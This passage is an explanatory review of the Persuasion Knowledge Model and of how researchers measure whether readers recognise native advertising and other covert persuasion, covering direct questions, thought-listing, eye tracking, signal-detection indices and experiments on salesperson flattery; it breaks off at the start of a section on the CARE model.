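# Persuasion knowledge and whether audiences recognize covert persuasion

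## The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about who tries to persuade, why, and with what tactics, and about how to respond. The term comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and offered a model of how people develop and use this knowledge.

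Suppose a newspaper's website runs an article about why so many people sleep badly. A mattress company paid for it, but it has a headline, a byline and quotations from a doctor, in the same typeface as the news around it. A small grey line above the headline gives the company's name next to the word "sponsored". A woman reads to the end, picks up something about bedroom temperature and old mattresses, and believes she has read the news. If a researcher asked her an hour later whether anyone had tried to sell her something that day, she would say no.

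Do people in her position usually notice? And is asking the targets of hidden persuasion enough to find out how much of it is going on?

The mattress article is native advertising, which is paid content that imitates the unpaid content around it. The grey line is a disclosure, a label or statement that someone has paid for the content or wants it to persuade. Covert persuasion is a broader category that includes any persuasion whose source or purpose someone hides or misrepresents, such as a holiday post by an influencer who doesn't mention that her hotel room was free. Native advertising can be covert even when it carries a disclosure, because readers may overlook the label.

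### The parts of the model

The model has two parties. The target is the person someone wants to influence. The agent is whoever the target believes is behind the attempt, whether a person, a company or a system. If the reader of the mattress article thinks of an agent at all, she thinks of the newspaper, not the mattress company. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* describe people in the model as switching easily between the two roles and keeping their knowledge as they do. For example, a woman who resists a car salesman's pitch may later talk her sister into a holiday.

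Targets bring several kinds of knowledge to the exchange, which Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* sort as follows:

- Topic knowledge: beliefs about the subject of the message. Here that means mattresses, sleep, and what a decent bed costs.
- Agent knowledge: beliefs about the character, competence and goals of whoever is behind the message.
- Persuasion knowledge: beliefs about how persuasion itself works.

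Earlier theories had neglected persuasion knowledge, which includes much more than the belief that advertisers want to sell things. According to *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, a study of when consumers draw on this knowledge, it includes beliefs about which tactics marketers use and how those tactics affect "psychological mediators", the inner states, such as attention, emotion or trust, through which a tactic works. The lecture notes add beliefs about whether a tactic is effective and appropriate. A shopper may think that the countdown clock on a sales page works by making people hurry, that it is effective, and that it is somewhat inappropriate, but she could also hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

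According to Chen Xing's notes, people rely on persuasion knowledge most when they know little about the topic, as with a new kind of product. Someone buying a first hearing aid cannot judge the device but can still judge the sales pitch, provided she recognizes it as one. A reader who knows nothing about mattresses and does not suspect that an article is promoting one can use neither topic knowledge nor persuasion knowledge.

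In this model, the persuasion attempt is the attempt as the target perceives it. Nordmo and Selart (2015), in *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, describe this as a shift of focus from how someone designs a message to how the receiver takes it. As the reader of the mattress article sees it, there is no persuasion attempt, so she is not coping badly with one.

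Friestad and Wright use "coping" for whatever the target does in response to a persuasion attempt, which includes more than resistance. Chen Xing's notes describe it as the target's effort to keep control of the outcome and reach her own goals, which may be a sound opinion of the product or the agent, or more skill at reading persuasion. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, describe two ways of coping, which are openness when a business seems to be helping a person towards her goals and scepticism when it seems to put its own goals first. A customer who knows that a shop assistant is trying to sell her a tent may listen more closely because the assistant knows more about tents. If she buys it, she has still coped, so her purchase is no evidence that she missed the attempt. A refusal would not show that she had spotted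 it either, since people turn down tents for many reasons.

Vonschallen (2026) has proposed a model of the persuader's side of the exchange for generative AI agents. In that model, the agent's knowledge of itself, its user and the context drives its persuasive behaviour, which then shapes the user's attitudes and actions. Friestad and Wright's model covers what the user knows about persuasion.

### The change of meaning

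The model's best-known idea is the change-of-meaning principle. Once a target sees an action as a tactic, the same action means something different to her, and she responds to the new meaning.

Gurney and colleagues give the example of Yelp, a review site where some restaurants' pages show a sanitary inspection grade. When a page has no grade, a diner who has never thought about why one might be missing will either not notice or assume it is an oversight or a glitch, so she will infer nothing about the kitchen's cleanliness.

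The page hasn't changed, but it now occurs to her that a restaurant with a bad grade would rather not show it. She sees the missing grade as something left out on purpose, perhaps for a shabby reason. She thinks worse of the kitchen and the owner, and she may look for the grade on the next page she opens.

"Unraveling theory", a standard economic argument, holds that a customer should infer without help that a restaurant that doesn't publish its score has the worst possible one. Suppose she first assumes that a missing score is average, say 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Any restaurant above 50 would gain by publishing, so those that don't publish must be in the lower half, and her estimate falls to 25. Restaurants between 25 and 50 would then gain by publishing, which lowers her estimate to 12.5, and so on until it reaches the bottom of the scale. The argument assumes that both sides are rational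 and that no one lies.

Real customers mostly do not reason this way. Gurney and colleagues review the evidence and cite work by Brown and coauthors on films that studios release without first showing them to critics. These films did significantly better at the box office than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed, usually without enthusiasm. Filmgoers inferred too little from the studios' decision to withhold the films from critics. The change-of-meaning principle may explain this, since people do not begin to draw such inferences until something makes them think of the silence as a tactic.

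Gurney and colleagues then tested whether the format of a message affects how people respond to missing information. They asked participants to imagine choosing a restaurant for dinner with friends, and gave them the details either on a Yelp-style page or through a conversation, such as a recorded phone call with the host. When the grade was missing, participants rated the restaurant lower after the conversation than after seeing the page, and were more likely to remember that something had been left out. Further experiments found the same pattern when the Google Assistant replaced the host and when participants were choosing a dog-walker. The researchers attribute the difference to people's intuitions about why someone would withhold the information. The size of the effect may not carry over to real choices, since participants were only imagining a dinner, but the experiments show fairly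 directly that people can see an omission as innocent in one format and strategic in another.

The change of meaning is better established than its consequences. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* notes that people know advertisers use babies, puppies and beautiful models to stir emotion, but says only that detecting such a tactic may lead them to resist. It also describes people who generalize from one bad experience to a rule such as "all advertising is untruthful". That rule offers some protection against advertisements, but it doesn't help people work out which article on a news site is an advertisement.

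### Where the knowledge comes from

Nielsen, Bellger and Siems describe the model as an extension of earlier work on consumers' scepticism towards marketers, which Wright named the "schemer schema" in 1986. A schema is an organized set of expectations about some kind of thing or person. Everyday Psych's *The Schemer's Schema* explains this one as our mental picture of people who try to take advantage of us and how we expect them to behave, and gives the example of a car salesperson who opens with a compliment. The 1994 model is broader because persuasion knowledge also covers honest persuaders, fair tactics and the target's own options.

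According to Chen Xing's notes, people acquire this knowledge over a lifetime, through experience, by watching others, and from their culture. Most people, for example, learn from parents, films and jokes to think poorly of used-car dealers long before they meet one. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that persuasion knowledge grows with age and exposure to marketing, though several studies have found that even young children have an elementary knowledge of marketers' tactics and sometimes respond negatively to persuasion attempts.

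Because persuasion knowledge develops, findings about it can go out of date. When marketers introduce a new tactic, people are slow to recognize it, but as word spreads, the tactic stops working as it did. Chen Xing's notes list this as a limit on the research because some results hold only for the years in which they were collected. An experiment on sponsored articles from the year newspapers began to carry them may have little bearing on readers who have seen them for a decade.

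People also seem to learn little from encountering covert persuasion. A man who overpays for a car and later hears what his neighbour paid learns something about salesmen, but the reader of the mattress article learns nothing about native advertising because nobody corrects her. If persuasion knowledge comes mainly from experience, people probably know most about the tactics they eventually notice.

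Even when persuasion is open, people's experience with it does not reliably predict what they notice. Nordmo and Selart reasoned that a lifetime of advertising, nearly all of it praise, might make people quicker to activate their persuasion knowledge when a message praises something than when it criticises it. They wrote claims for and against an ocean-farming company and measured how far people felt that someone was trying to persuade them. Contrary to that reasoning, the messages against the company, the less familiar kind, produced substantially more scepticism and more awareness of persuasion. Two experiments about one company are limited evidence, however.

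### Thirty years of research on the model

Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, find that the 1994 article has grown in importance and has inspired work well outside consumer psychology. They say a major strength of this research is that it has investigated effects that apply to advertising in traditional media. They criticize the field for being better at demonstrating effects than at explaining them, and for staying too close to traditional advertising.

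Dual-processing theories hold that people handle a message either by working through its arguments or by relying on quick cues such as how attractive or popular the speaker is. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* sketches how these theories might fit with persuasion knowledge. A follower who knows that an influencer was paid for a recommendation may start to question the message, while one who does not know may simply go by looks and popularity. On this account, recognizing persuasion often switches a person from the quick way to the careful one. That is plausible, but if people must read carefully to recognize an article as an advertisement, and read carefully only after recognizing it, something else has to start the process.

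The other criticism applies directly to the mattress article. Isaac and Calder want the research to include content marketing, in which companies publish articles, videos and other material that people might want for its own sake. They had already written in a working paper, *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* (Isaac and Calder, 2023), that the model must include what consumers know about marketing through media and the situational cues that activate this knowledge. Knowing every sales tactic used in furniture showrooms would not have helped the woman reading her newspaper. She needed to know that newspapers sell advertising space in the form of articles, and she needed something on the page to remind her of that.

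Researchers who study persuasion knowledge in the laboratory often prompt participants to think about it first, frequently by dwelling on marketers' bad motives. In *Priming Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2020) compared such one-sided prompts with balanced ones that mention good motives as well as bad. In three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they showed that the two kinds of prompt can have different effects on scepticism. Some of the scepticism that the literature attributes to persuasion knowledge may therefore come from the prompt. Experiments that use these prompts also can't measure how often people notice persuasion unaided, because participants have just been reminded about marketers' motives.

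### What the model leaves open

Nearly everything in the model happens after the target has perceived a persuasion attempt. Friestad and Wright describe how people can then reinterpret the action, judge the agent, resist, or go along with it. The model includes no figure for how often people perceive an attempt, and could hardly include one, because this depends on how well the agent has hidden it.

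Friestad and Wright saw the gap and wrote, in a passage that Nordmo and Selart quote, that a complete theory of persuasion would have to explain what in an agent's behaviour can "disguise a tactic" and what makes it look "heavy-handed or transparent". The question also has practical importance for companies. Nielsen and colleagues, who apply the model to customers' suspicions of "washing" (as in greenwashing), want to establish exactly when the suspicion arises, because from then on a company's message works against the company.

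People can have persuasion knowledge without using it. A reader might be able to explain native advertising to a friend and still miss it in a newspaper. Even if most people in a survey say they have heard of sponsored articles, the survey does not show how many of them would spot one. A reader may also identify something as an advertisement without grasping that its maker wants to change her mind, so researchers measure the two separately.

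People also sometimes detect persuasion where there is none. *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, which reports three studies of consumers' beliefs about marketing, found that people with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings make this error, though they also detect real persuasion. People who scored better on objective tests of sense-making made fewer false detections. A person's report that a message tried to manipulate her is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people like her say the same about messages that didn't.

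A reader's failure to report a persuasion attempt is also hard to interpret. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, more recent research suggests that people can use persuasion knowledge to resist automatically and unconsciously. If so, some readers may discount a sponsored article without being able to report it, and in a survey they would give the same answer as the woman who took it for news.

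## How studies measure recognition

Suppose a hundred people read the mattress article. Sixty might look at the grey line above the headline, forty might say yes when a researcher asks whether the page contained advertising, and ten might mention without prompting that a mattress company paid for the article. A study could report any of these numbers as the share who "recognized" the advertisement.

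Published recognition rates vary widely. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn showed people native advertising, ordinary advertising and unpaid news or editorials, and 37% of respondents thought the native advertising was paid content. In *The Effects of Native Advertising Disclosure Format on Audience Perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) found that only 9% of people who saw a sponsored article identified it as advertising. The studies used different readers, articles and questions, and the difference in questions may account for much of the gap.

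### Four steps

Studies of recognition measure at least four different things:

- Seeing the label: the reader's eyes rest on the grey line and she takes in the word "sponsored".
- Recognizing advertising: she identifies the article as an advertisement.
- Understanding persuasive intent: she grasps that the mattress company wants to change what she thinks of her old mattress.
- Believing oneself influenced: she thinks the article has affected her own opinion or plans.

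A reader can see the label without understanding what it means. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite several studies in which many people did not understand that "sponsored" meant paid advertising.

A reader can recognize an advertisement without relying on its label. *Informing Consumers about "Hidden" Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016), a review of 21 studies of disclosures, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues on advertorials, which are magazine advertisements that imitate articles. Only 29% of people who saw a labelled advertorial could recall the label, but Kim and colleagues argued that most readers had recognized the advertorial as an advertisement from its content. *Native Advertising in a Mobile Era* (Amazeen, 2021) uses a model by Wojdynski and Evans in which a reader may learn from the disclosure that an article is advertising, or work it out from features of the article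 and the page.

People may sense persuasion without thinking of advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite an experiment by Kim and Hancock in which online advertorials brought to mind ideas related to persuasion, but not the idea of an advertisement. A researcher who asked these readers only about advertising would conclude that they hadn't sensed any persuasion.

A reader's belief that the article influenced her is the hardest of the four to check, because she would have to know what she would think now if she had never read it. She can only guess, and her guess may depend more on her general view of advertising than on this article. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* (2024) grouped people by their understanding of tactics, their awareness of how sponsored content affects them, and their scepticism, and called the largest group "Naïve".

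### Direct questions

The simplest method is to ask people whether they saw any advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski did this with 800 American adults. Most saw a Bank of America-sponsored article about smartphone banking, while a smaller control group saw it as an ordinary news article with a display advertisement in the middle. When asked whether there was any advertising on the page, 48% of the whole sample said yes.

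The researchers then asked the people who had said yes where the advertising was and why they thought it was advertising. Two assistants read the answers and counted people as having recognized the native advertisement if they said that the article, or the whole page, was or seemed like advertising. This produced the 9% figure, so most people who had said yes did not identify the article. If the study had asked only the first question, its recognition rate would have been several times too high.

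The follow-up question can also produce a rate that is too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some people may have taken "advertising" to mean display advertisements. A reader who understood the word that way would have answered no and never reached the follow-up, even if they knew that a bank had paid for the article. The researchers tried to limit the undercount by counting ambiguous answers as recognition, but they had no follow-up answers from people who had said no.

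Multiple-choice questions avoid some of this confusion because the researcher spells out the possible answers, but they also make guessing easier. A person who has never wondered who paid for an article may pick "a company" because it is on the list, and the researcher can't tell her answer from that of someone who knew before being asked.

A recognition question asked after the page is gone also tests memory. Amazeen and Wojdynski asked people which of five news organizations had published the article. Of those who had read it on a page from Vox, an online news site, only 27% chose Vox, and about half said they did not remember. People who forget the publisher within minutes may also forget a label they saw and understood.

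A direct question can also create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. Someone who took the mattress article for news may reconsider when a researcher asks whether it was an advertisement, since people seldom ask that about news. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe an experiment by Carr and Hayes in which readers found a blogger less credible when his camera review included a statement that he had received no benefit for it than when it included no statement. The denial seems to have made readers wonder why he brought it up. A researcher's question could well have the same effect, although this experiment did not test that.

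What participants are told before they read also affects how many recognize an advertisement. In Amazeen's two experiments, some participants read an article as they would if they had found it themselves, while others were told in advance that they would answer questions about its format, author and source. In the second experiment, 28% of the forewarned readers recognized the native advertisement, compared with 8% of the others. The true difference is probably smaller, because the 8% appears to include people who saw a version without the sponsor's label. Even so, a study that tells participants to watch for the source measures how well people can recognize advertising when they try, and they may recognize it much less often in everyday reading.

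### Open questions and remarks

Researchers can avoid suggesting the idea of advertising to participants by asking what they were thinking about while they looked at the page, a method called thought-listing. If a reader writes "why is Ben & Jerry's telling me this?", the researchers' question very likely didn't prompt her suspicion.

Thought-listing can underestimate recognition because people don't write down everything they notice. A reader may notice the sponsor, find it unremarkable, and write only about the article's subject. Researchers would then count her among those who missed the advertisement. This is likely to happen more often as people get used to sponsored articles, so a low recognition rate on an open question could mean either that people don't notice native advertising or that it no longer surprises them.

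Amazeen combined thought listing with direct questions. Participants first listed their thoughts, then did a short unrelated task, and then answered whether they remembered any advertising, where it was, and how they knew. Coders read everything each person had written, so someone who answered no could still count as having recognized the advertisement if her earlier thoughts showed that she had. Asking the direct questions last keeps them from influencing the listed thoughts. The method still depends on the coders, who agreed closely with each other in this study, and on participants' willingness to write more than a few words.

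Researchers can also record what people say as they read, or interview them about what they notice. Amazeen cites interview research by Krouwer and colleagues in which people using a mobile news app could generally identify native advertising. She suggests that people read more attentively in apps than in web browsers. Sitting with a researcher who is interested in the page probably also makes them more attentive. Their remarks are therefore good evidence of how people work out that something is an advertisement, but they don't reliably show how often people do so when alone.

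### Rating scales

Many studies ask people how strongly they agree, often on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "this post is advertising". A scale can capture a weak suspicion that a yes-or-no question would miss. However, the statement also introduces the idea to participants who had not thought of it. Studies also usually report the results as averages. If one group averages 4.5 and another 3.9, the first was more inclined to call the post advertising, but the averages don't show how many people in either group recognized the post as advertising.

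Similar scores can also mean different things. According to Boerman and van Reijmersdal, studies of disclosures measure persuasion knowledge with many different items. All the studies measure whether people realize that the content is advertising, but some add questions about its persuasive intent and combine the answers. In *This Post Is Sponsored* (2017), a study of celebrities' posts on Facebook, Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa separate conceptual persuasion knowledge, which is recognition of the advertising, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which is distrust of the post. A score that mixes the two would be hard to interpret, because a person may recognize an advertisement and trust it, or distrust a post that nobody paid for.

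Wei and colleagues told some participants before a radio show that a brand had paid for it (Boerman and van Reijmersdal also review this experiment). Afterwards, these participants were more likely than the others to agree that the show mentioned the brand because an advertiser had paid. Wei and colleagues used this question to check that people had taken in the information, and it worked. Other researchers use very similar questions to measure persuasion knowledge, but people who have just been told the answer can give it without any knowledge of persuasion.

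Some scales measure what people know about sponsored content in general instead of what they think of a particular item. The most detailed has nine parts. Some cover knowledge, such as who pays for a brand to appear in a television programme, what the advertiser hopes to gain, and how such placements affect oneself and others. The rest cover scepticism, liking, and whether the practice is appropriate. People's answers to the evaluative parts tend to correlate, but the knowledge parts do not measure a single ability, so a person who knows who pays may know little about the tactics. A high score on general knowledge does not show that someone noticed a particular advertisement.

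That questionnaire tests recognition with three examples: one without a brand, one with a subtle placement and one with a prominent placement. People scored higher when they retook the test five weeks later, probably because they had learned from the first round what to look for.

### Eye tracking

Eye tracking uses a camera, rather than questions, to record where a person looks and for how long. The researcher counts a fixation when the eyes stay on the label for a minimum time. In one experiment on television disclosures that Boerman and van Reijmersdal review, the minimum was 80 milliseconds, and the share of viewers who fixated on the disclosure ranged from 8% to 94% depending on its type.

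Eye tracking is better at ruling out that a reader used an advertising label than at establishing that she understood it. If her eyes never rested on the label, she probably learned little from it, although she may have recognized the advertisement in another way. A fixation can be as short as 80 milliseconds, so a reader whose eyes did rest on the label may have read it or only glanced at it without taking it in.

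Studies without eye tracking usually ask people whether they remember the label. Across the television and film studies in the review, between 16% and 76% of participants did. Remembering a label is a stricter test than glancing at it, because the person must have taken it in and retained it, but the test can't distinguish people who forgot the label from people who never saw it.

### Hits and false alarms

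All these instruments have the problem that some people report advertising more readily than others. Someone who believes that companies pay for everything in the newspaper will correctly identify every sponsored article and misidentify every other article, so her perfect score on the sponsored ones doesn't measure how well she can tell the two kinds apart.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing judgements made on uncertain evidence, separately measures how well a person can distinguish two states of the world and how cautious she is about giving a particular answer. Accuracy depends on both, according to the theory's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Singh and Churchill, in *Using the Theory of Signal Detection to Improve Ad Recognition Testing*, proposed using it in tests of whether people remember seeing an advertisement, because scores on those tests reflected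 response habits as well as memory. Gawronski has applied it to fake news, where a person who calls a false story fake may be good at spotting falsehoods or may simply call most news fake.

To use the theory, a researcher needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of people exposed to persuasion who report it. The false-alarm rate is the share of people not exposed to persuasion who report it all the same. The index of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

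d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Higher proportions give positive values, and lower ones give negative values.

The formula is based on the assumption that every article arouses some suspicion, and that sponsored articles arouse more on average. The levels of suspicion for the two kinds of article form overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres. Each reader has a threshold and reports advertising when her suspicion passes it. If she lowers the threshold, she makes more hits and more false alarms, but d′ does not change because the curves stay where they are. If readers cannot distinguish the two kinds of article at all, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and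 d′ is 0.

In one imaginary group, 70% of the people who saw a sponsored article say they saw advertising, as do 40% of those who saw an ordinary article. In a second imaginary group, the figures are 30% and 6%.

First group: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

Second group: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.06) = −0.524 − (−1.555) ≈ 1.03

The second group reports less than half as many of the advertisements, yet it is better at telling them apart from ordinary articles. Its reports are also more often correct. If 100 people in each group saw the sponsored article and 100 saw the ordinary one, the first group would make 110 reports, with 70 correct (64%), and the second would make 36 reports, with 30 correct (83%).

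A second index, c, measures how cautious people are about reporting persuasion. It is minus one half of the sum of the two z values, so a positive value means that people hold back and a negative value means that they report freely. Since c is about −0.14 for the first group and 1.04 for the second, most of the difference in their hit rates comes from how readily they report persuasion.

The second group is still a worry for someone who wants to warn the public about hidden advertising, because 70% of its members did not report it. Researchers can use the hit rate to find how much persuasion goes unreported, and d′ to measure how well people can tell it from everything else.

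### Studies that also showed unpaid content

If every participant in a study sees an advertisement, researchers can't calculate a false-alarm rate or d′, which depends on it. Adding a control group doesn't always solve this problem. Amazeen and Wojdynski's control group saw a real display advertisement, so they were also correct if they answered yes when asked about advertising on the page.

In Amazeen's later experiments, participants saw an article about mobile banking or ice cream under the masthead of the *New York Times*. For most, it carried the line "Sponsored Content by" followed by the company's name. The control groups saw the same article with an invented reporter's byline. Among 565 people recruited online, 20% of those who saw the sponsored version recognized it as advertising, while 2% of the control group called their version advertising. Among 82 students, the figures were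 22% and 0%.

In a summary for the Institute for Public Relations, McKinnon, Fullerton and Kendrick report a test of 727 public relations students. Of these, 96% identified a banner as advertising, 64% identified a story labelled "sponsored content" as advertising, and 83% recognized that an article with a byline was not advertising. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share who mistook the article for advertising, was therefore at most 17%, and lower if some of the remaining students were unsure.

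The values of d′ in this table follow from those percentages.

| Source | What people saw | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazeen, online participants | Sponsored article | 20% | 2% | about 1.2 |
| Amazeen, students | Sponsored article | 22% | 0% | about 1.3 |
| Institute for Public Relations | Sponsored story | 64% | up to 17% | at least 1.3 |
| Institute for Public Relations | Banner advertisement | 96% | up to 17% | at least 2.7 |

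The public relations students identified the sponsored story about three times as often as Amazeen's participants did, but their d′ may be hardly any higher. They knew they had to decide whether each item was advertising, and they were more willing to say that it was, sometimes wrongly. If all of the 17% were false alarms, this willingness accounts for nearly the whole difference in hits. If many of the 17% were only unsure, the students were also better at telling advertising from other content.

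The d′ value for Amazeen's students is rough. A false-alarm rate of zero has no finite z value, so the calculation uses the common convention of counting half a false alarm among the roughly 27 people in the control groups. A single actual false alarm would have reduced d′ to about 1.0.

Amazeen's false-alarm rates may also be too low for a fair comparison. Everyone in her control groups was told to read only as long as the article interested them, but some of those who saw the sponsored version were told they would be asked about its source. That warning might have made readers more alert, which could increase false alarms as well as hits.

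It is also debatable whether a false alarm in these experiments was an error. The control groups read text from real advertisements for Bank of America and Ben & Jerry's, with a reporter's name in place of the sponsor's. A reader who said the piece sounded like an ice cream advertisement would have been counted as raising a false alarm, even though the text did come from one.

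## Laboratory experiments on what makes people suspect persuasion

When a sales assistant tells a customer that the colour of a jacket brings out her eyes, she can't tell from the words alone whether the compliment is a kindness or a sales technique. Researchers test what makes people suspicious by keeping the compliment the same and changing the circumstances, such as when the assistant gives it or how much attention the customer can spare.

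### A salesperson's compliment

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use persuasion knowledge when they infer that a salesperson's behaviour may have a persuasive motive. They expected this inference to depend on how readily such a motive comes to mind (accessibility) and how much mental effort the person can spare (cognitive capacity).

The experiments varied accessibility by changing when the salesperson flattered the customer. Before a purchase, the reason for a compliment is easy to guess. Afterwards, the salesperson has less to gain from flattery because the customer has already paid. The experiments varied capacity by comparing people in the customer's position, who were busy with the exchange, with people who only observed it.

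According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, both customers and observers became suspicious and thought the salesperson less sincere when the flattery came before the purchase. When it came afterwards, the observers were still sceptical, but the customers were more trusting. Campbell and Kirmani also looked for suspicion in the participants' thoughts and in what they inferred about the salesperson's intentions. These measures accounted for the differences in how sincere the salesperson seemed, so the observers had apparently thought of a reason to distrust them.

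The explanation comes from attribution theory, which deals with how people explain each other's behaviour. On this account, a person first forms an automatic impression of someone ("what a nice assistant"), then corrects it for anything in the situation that might explain the behaviour ("but he probably earns commission"). The correction takes effort. A customer who is busy listening, answering, looking at the jacket and working out whether she can afford it may never get past the first impression, while an onlooker has enough attention free to make the correction.

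This may be surprising, since the customer's money is at stake and she has more reason to be on her guard. Campbell and Kirmani's results are evidence against Friestad and Wright's description of persuasion knowledge as "hovering in readiness" in cases where the motive isn't obvious.

A reminder can make up for the lack of attention. After Campbell and Kirmani brought persuasion motives to mind in a way unrelated to the sale, busy customers became more suspicious of the compliment. Bringing other ideas to mind had the reverse effect and could stop even the observers from using their persuasion knowledge. Thinking about persuaders' motives aroused suspicion, but thinking about their tactics in general did not. A customer may therefore know a lot about how salespeople use flattery without asking why a particular one is flattering her.

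Customers and onlookers differ in more than spare attention. The customer may want to believe a compliment about herself, and onlookers may dislike the flatterer out of envy. PsyPost's *The price of envy* describes experiments in which people who watched someone else receive flattery compared themselves with that person and felt envious, especially when the person was a student at their own university. Their gut reactions were as negative when the flattery seemed sincere as when they had good reason to think it insincere.

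Envy could explain part of the gap in suspicion between customers and onlookers, but neither envy nor a wish to believe the compliment explains why an unrelated reminder made customers more suspicious. Limited attention explains both results, so Campbell and Kirmani's account is still the better one, though their comparison of customers with onlookers may overstate how much attention matters.

The woman reading the mattress article is in something like the customer's position, because following an argument about sleep takes attention that she might otherwise give to who paid for the article. Amazeen warned some readers to expect questions about the source, which gave them a reason to read as an onlooker would. This may be one reason they recognized the native advertisement more often than the other readers did.

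### Suspicion without effort

Other experiments suggest that people can become suspicious with very little thought, and sometimes with little cause. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main asked people to respond to written scenarios in which a salesperson flattered them before or after a purchase. Those who imagined flattery beforehand reacted negatively, and Main judged that they had adjusted accurately for the salesperson's motive. Those who imagined it afterwards reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. Main calls this the "sinister attribution error", the mistake of reading a bad motive into behaviour that gives little reason for it.

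Main, Dahl and Darke then ran a study at a real sales counter, and Florida State University (2007) summarized it for the public. The participants were 102 sunglasses shoppers (37 men and 65 women). Clerks complimented some shoppers before the purchase and gave others the same compliments afterwards. In a control condition, the clerks chatted with the customers. According to UBC News, the counter was a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union building, and all the shoppers were students. The researchers interpreted the results as further evidence of the sinister attribution error. If the three groups were of equal size, each had only about 34 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

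These findings can be reconciled with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that customers were relatively trusting after a purchase. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with onlookers, while Main compared customers' reactions with what the situation justified. A customer could be less suspicious than an onlooker and still be more suspicious than the situation justifies.

Without knowing the clerk's real motive, we also can't tell which of the customers' suspicions were correct. A clerk who compliments a customer after she has paid may still hope that she will come back, or that she won't return the sunglasses. If so, some of the suspicion that Main counted as an error was correct.

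Stronger evidence that suspicion can be automatic comes from research on slogans, summarized by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013). The researchers studied "reverse priming", in which people react against a message, as when a slogan about thrift makes them more willing to spend. They found that people corrected for a persuasion tactic automatically, and that a tactic could trigger this correction subliminally. They thought long experience of marketing had made the response a habit.

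The response depended on what participants paid attention to. When the researchers drew their attention to how creative a slogan was, participants resisted it less and responded more favourably. Brand names could produce the same backlash as slogans once the researchers led participants to think of brands as a persuasion tactic.

This can plausibly be reconciled with Campbell and Kirmani's account if people correct automatically for tactics they have seen thousands of times, but need free attention to correct for less familiar or more ambiguous ones. Nearly everyone has seen slogans all their lives. A compliment from someone who has already made the sale is ambiguous, and an article that looks like news gives readers even fewer signs of persuasion. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

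People can also recognize a persuasion tactic and still respond to it. In experiments by Chan and Sengupta, participants read a leaflet in which a store flattered its customers (HKUST, 2010). Of those who chose a coupon right after viewing the leaflet, 54% took the flattering store's, compared with 80% of those who chose after a delay. Chan and Sengupta attribute the difference to implicit attitudes, the quick likes and dislikes that remain when people don't stop to correct them. In another study, reading that the store had high prices and a limited range of clothes lowered participants' stated opinion of it but not their implicit liking. Making people feel good about themselves beforehand, for example by having them write about one of their good qualities, did weaken the effect of the flattery.

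### Signs in the message

In *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent*, Campbell (1995) studied what happens when an advertiser works hard for attention, for instance by withholding the brand's name until the end. Campbell argued that people compare what they put into an advertisement, mainly time and attention, with what they get out of it. If the advertiser seems to gain much more than they do, they are more likely to infer manipulative intent, that is, to believe the advertiser is trying to persuade them by unfair or inappropriate means. When they do, the advertisement persuades them less.

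On this account, a reader who discovers only at the end of the article that the mattress company sponsored it may feel more manipulated than if she had known from the beginning, because she has already spent several minutes reading. If she never discovers the sponsor, she won't see the article as an exchange that could be unfair. Campbell tested conspicuous tactics, so her results apply best to advertisements that people already know to be advertisements.

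Small details of a claim can also make people suspicious. In an experiment summarized by the University of Maryland, Kirmani showed people an advertisement claiming that consumers had rated a camera's pictures above those of another brand. She varied who had conducted the study behind the claim and how precise the comparison was. People thought the advertiser was highly manipulative when the company had run the study itself and compared the camera only with "the leading brand". They thought it was moderately manipulative when the comparison was just as vague but the study came from an independent source such as *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products.

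Kirmani also deliberately made some participants suspicious by asking them to rate how suspicious they were of the advertisement and the company. Surveys use similar questions to measure recognition.

Kirmani found that reactions to such signs depend on whether people concentrate on avoiding losses (a prevention focus) or on possible gains (a promotion focus). When the signs of manipulation were moderate, prevention-focused people were more likely to use their persuasion knowledge, and they rated the brand lower. When the signs were blatant or absent, the two groups' ratings did not differ. The question about suspicion made promotion-focused people as vigilant as prevention-focused people. Temperament seems to matter mainly when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in covert persuasion.

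A persuader's good reputation can offset a suspicious detail. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) studied disclaimers read quickly at the end of advertisements. They argue that the speed makes people think the advertiser is hiding something, unless they already trust the brand. Readers who trust their newspaper might excuse odd features of a sponsored article for the same reason, but the study did not test this.

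### A model of the causes

Wojdynski and Evans (2020) reviewed research on covert advertising and drew it together in the Covert Advertising Recognition and Effects model, or CARE. The model lists things that may lead someone to recognize a hidden advertisement, and maps several routes from recognition to changes in what the person thinks or does. The causes that researchers have examined with it fall into four groups:

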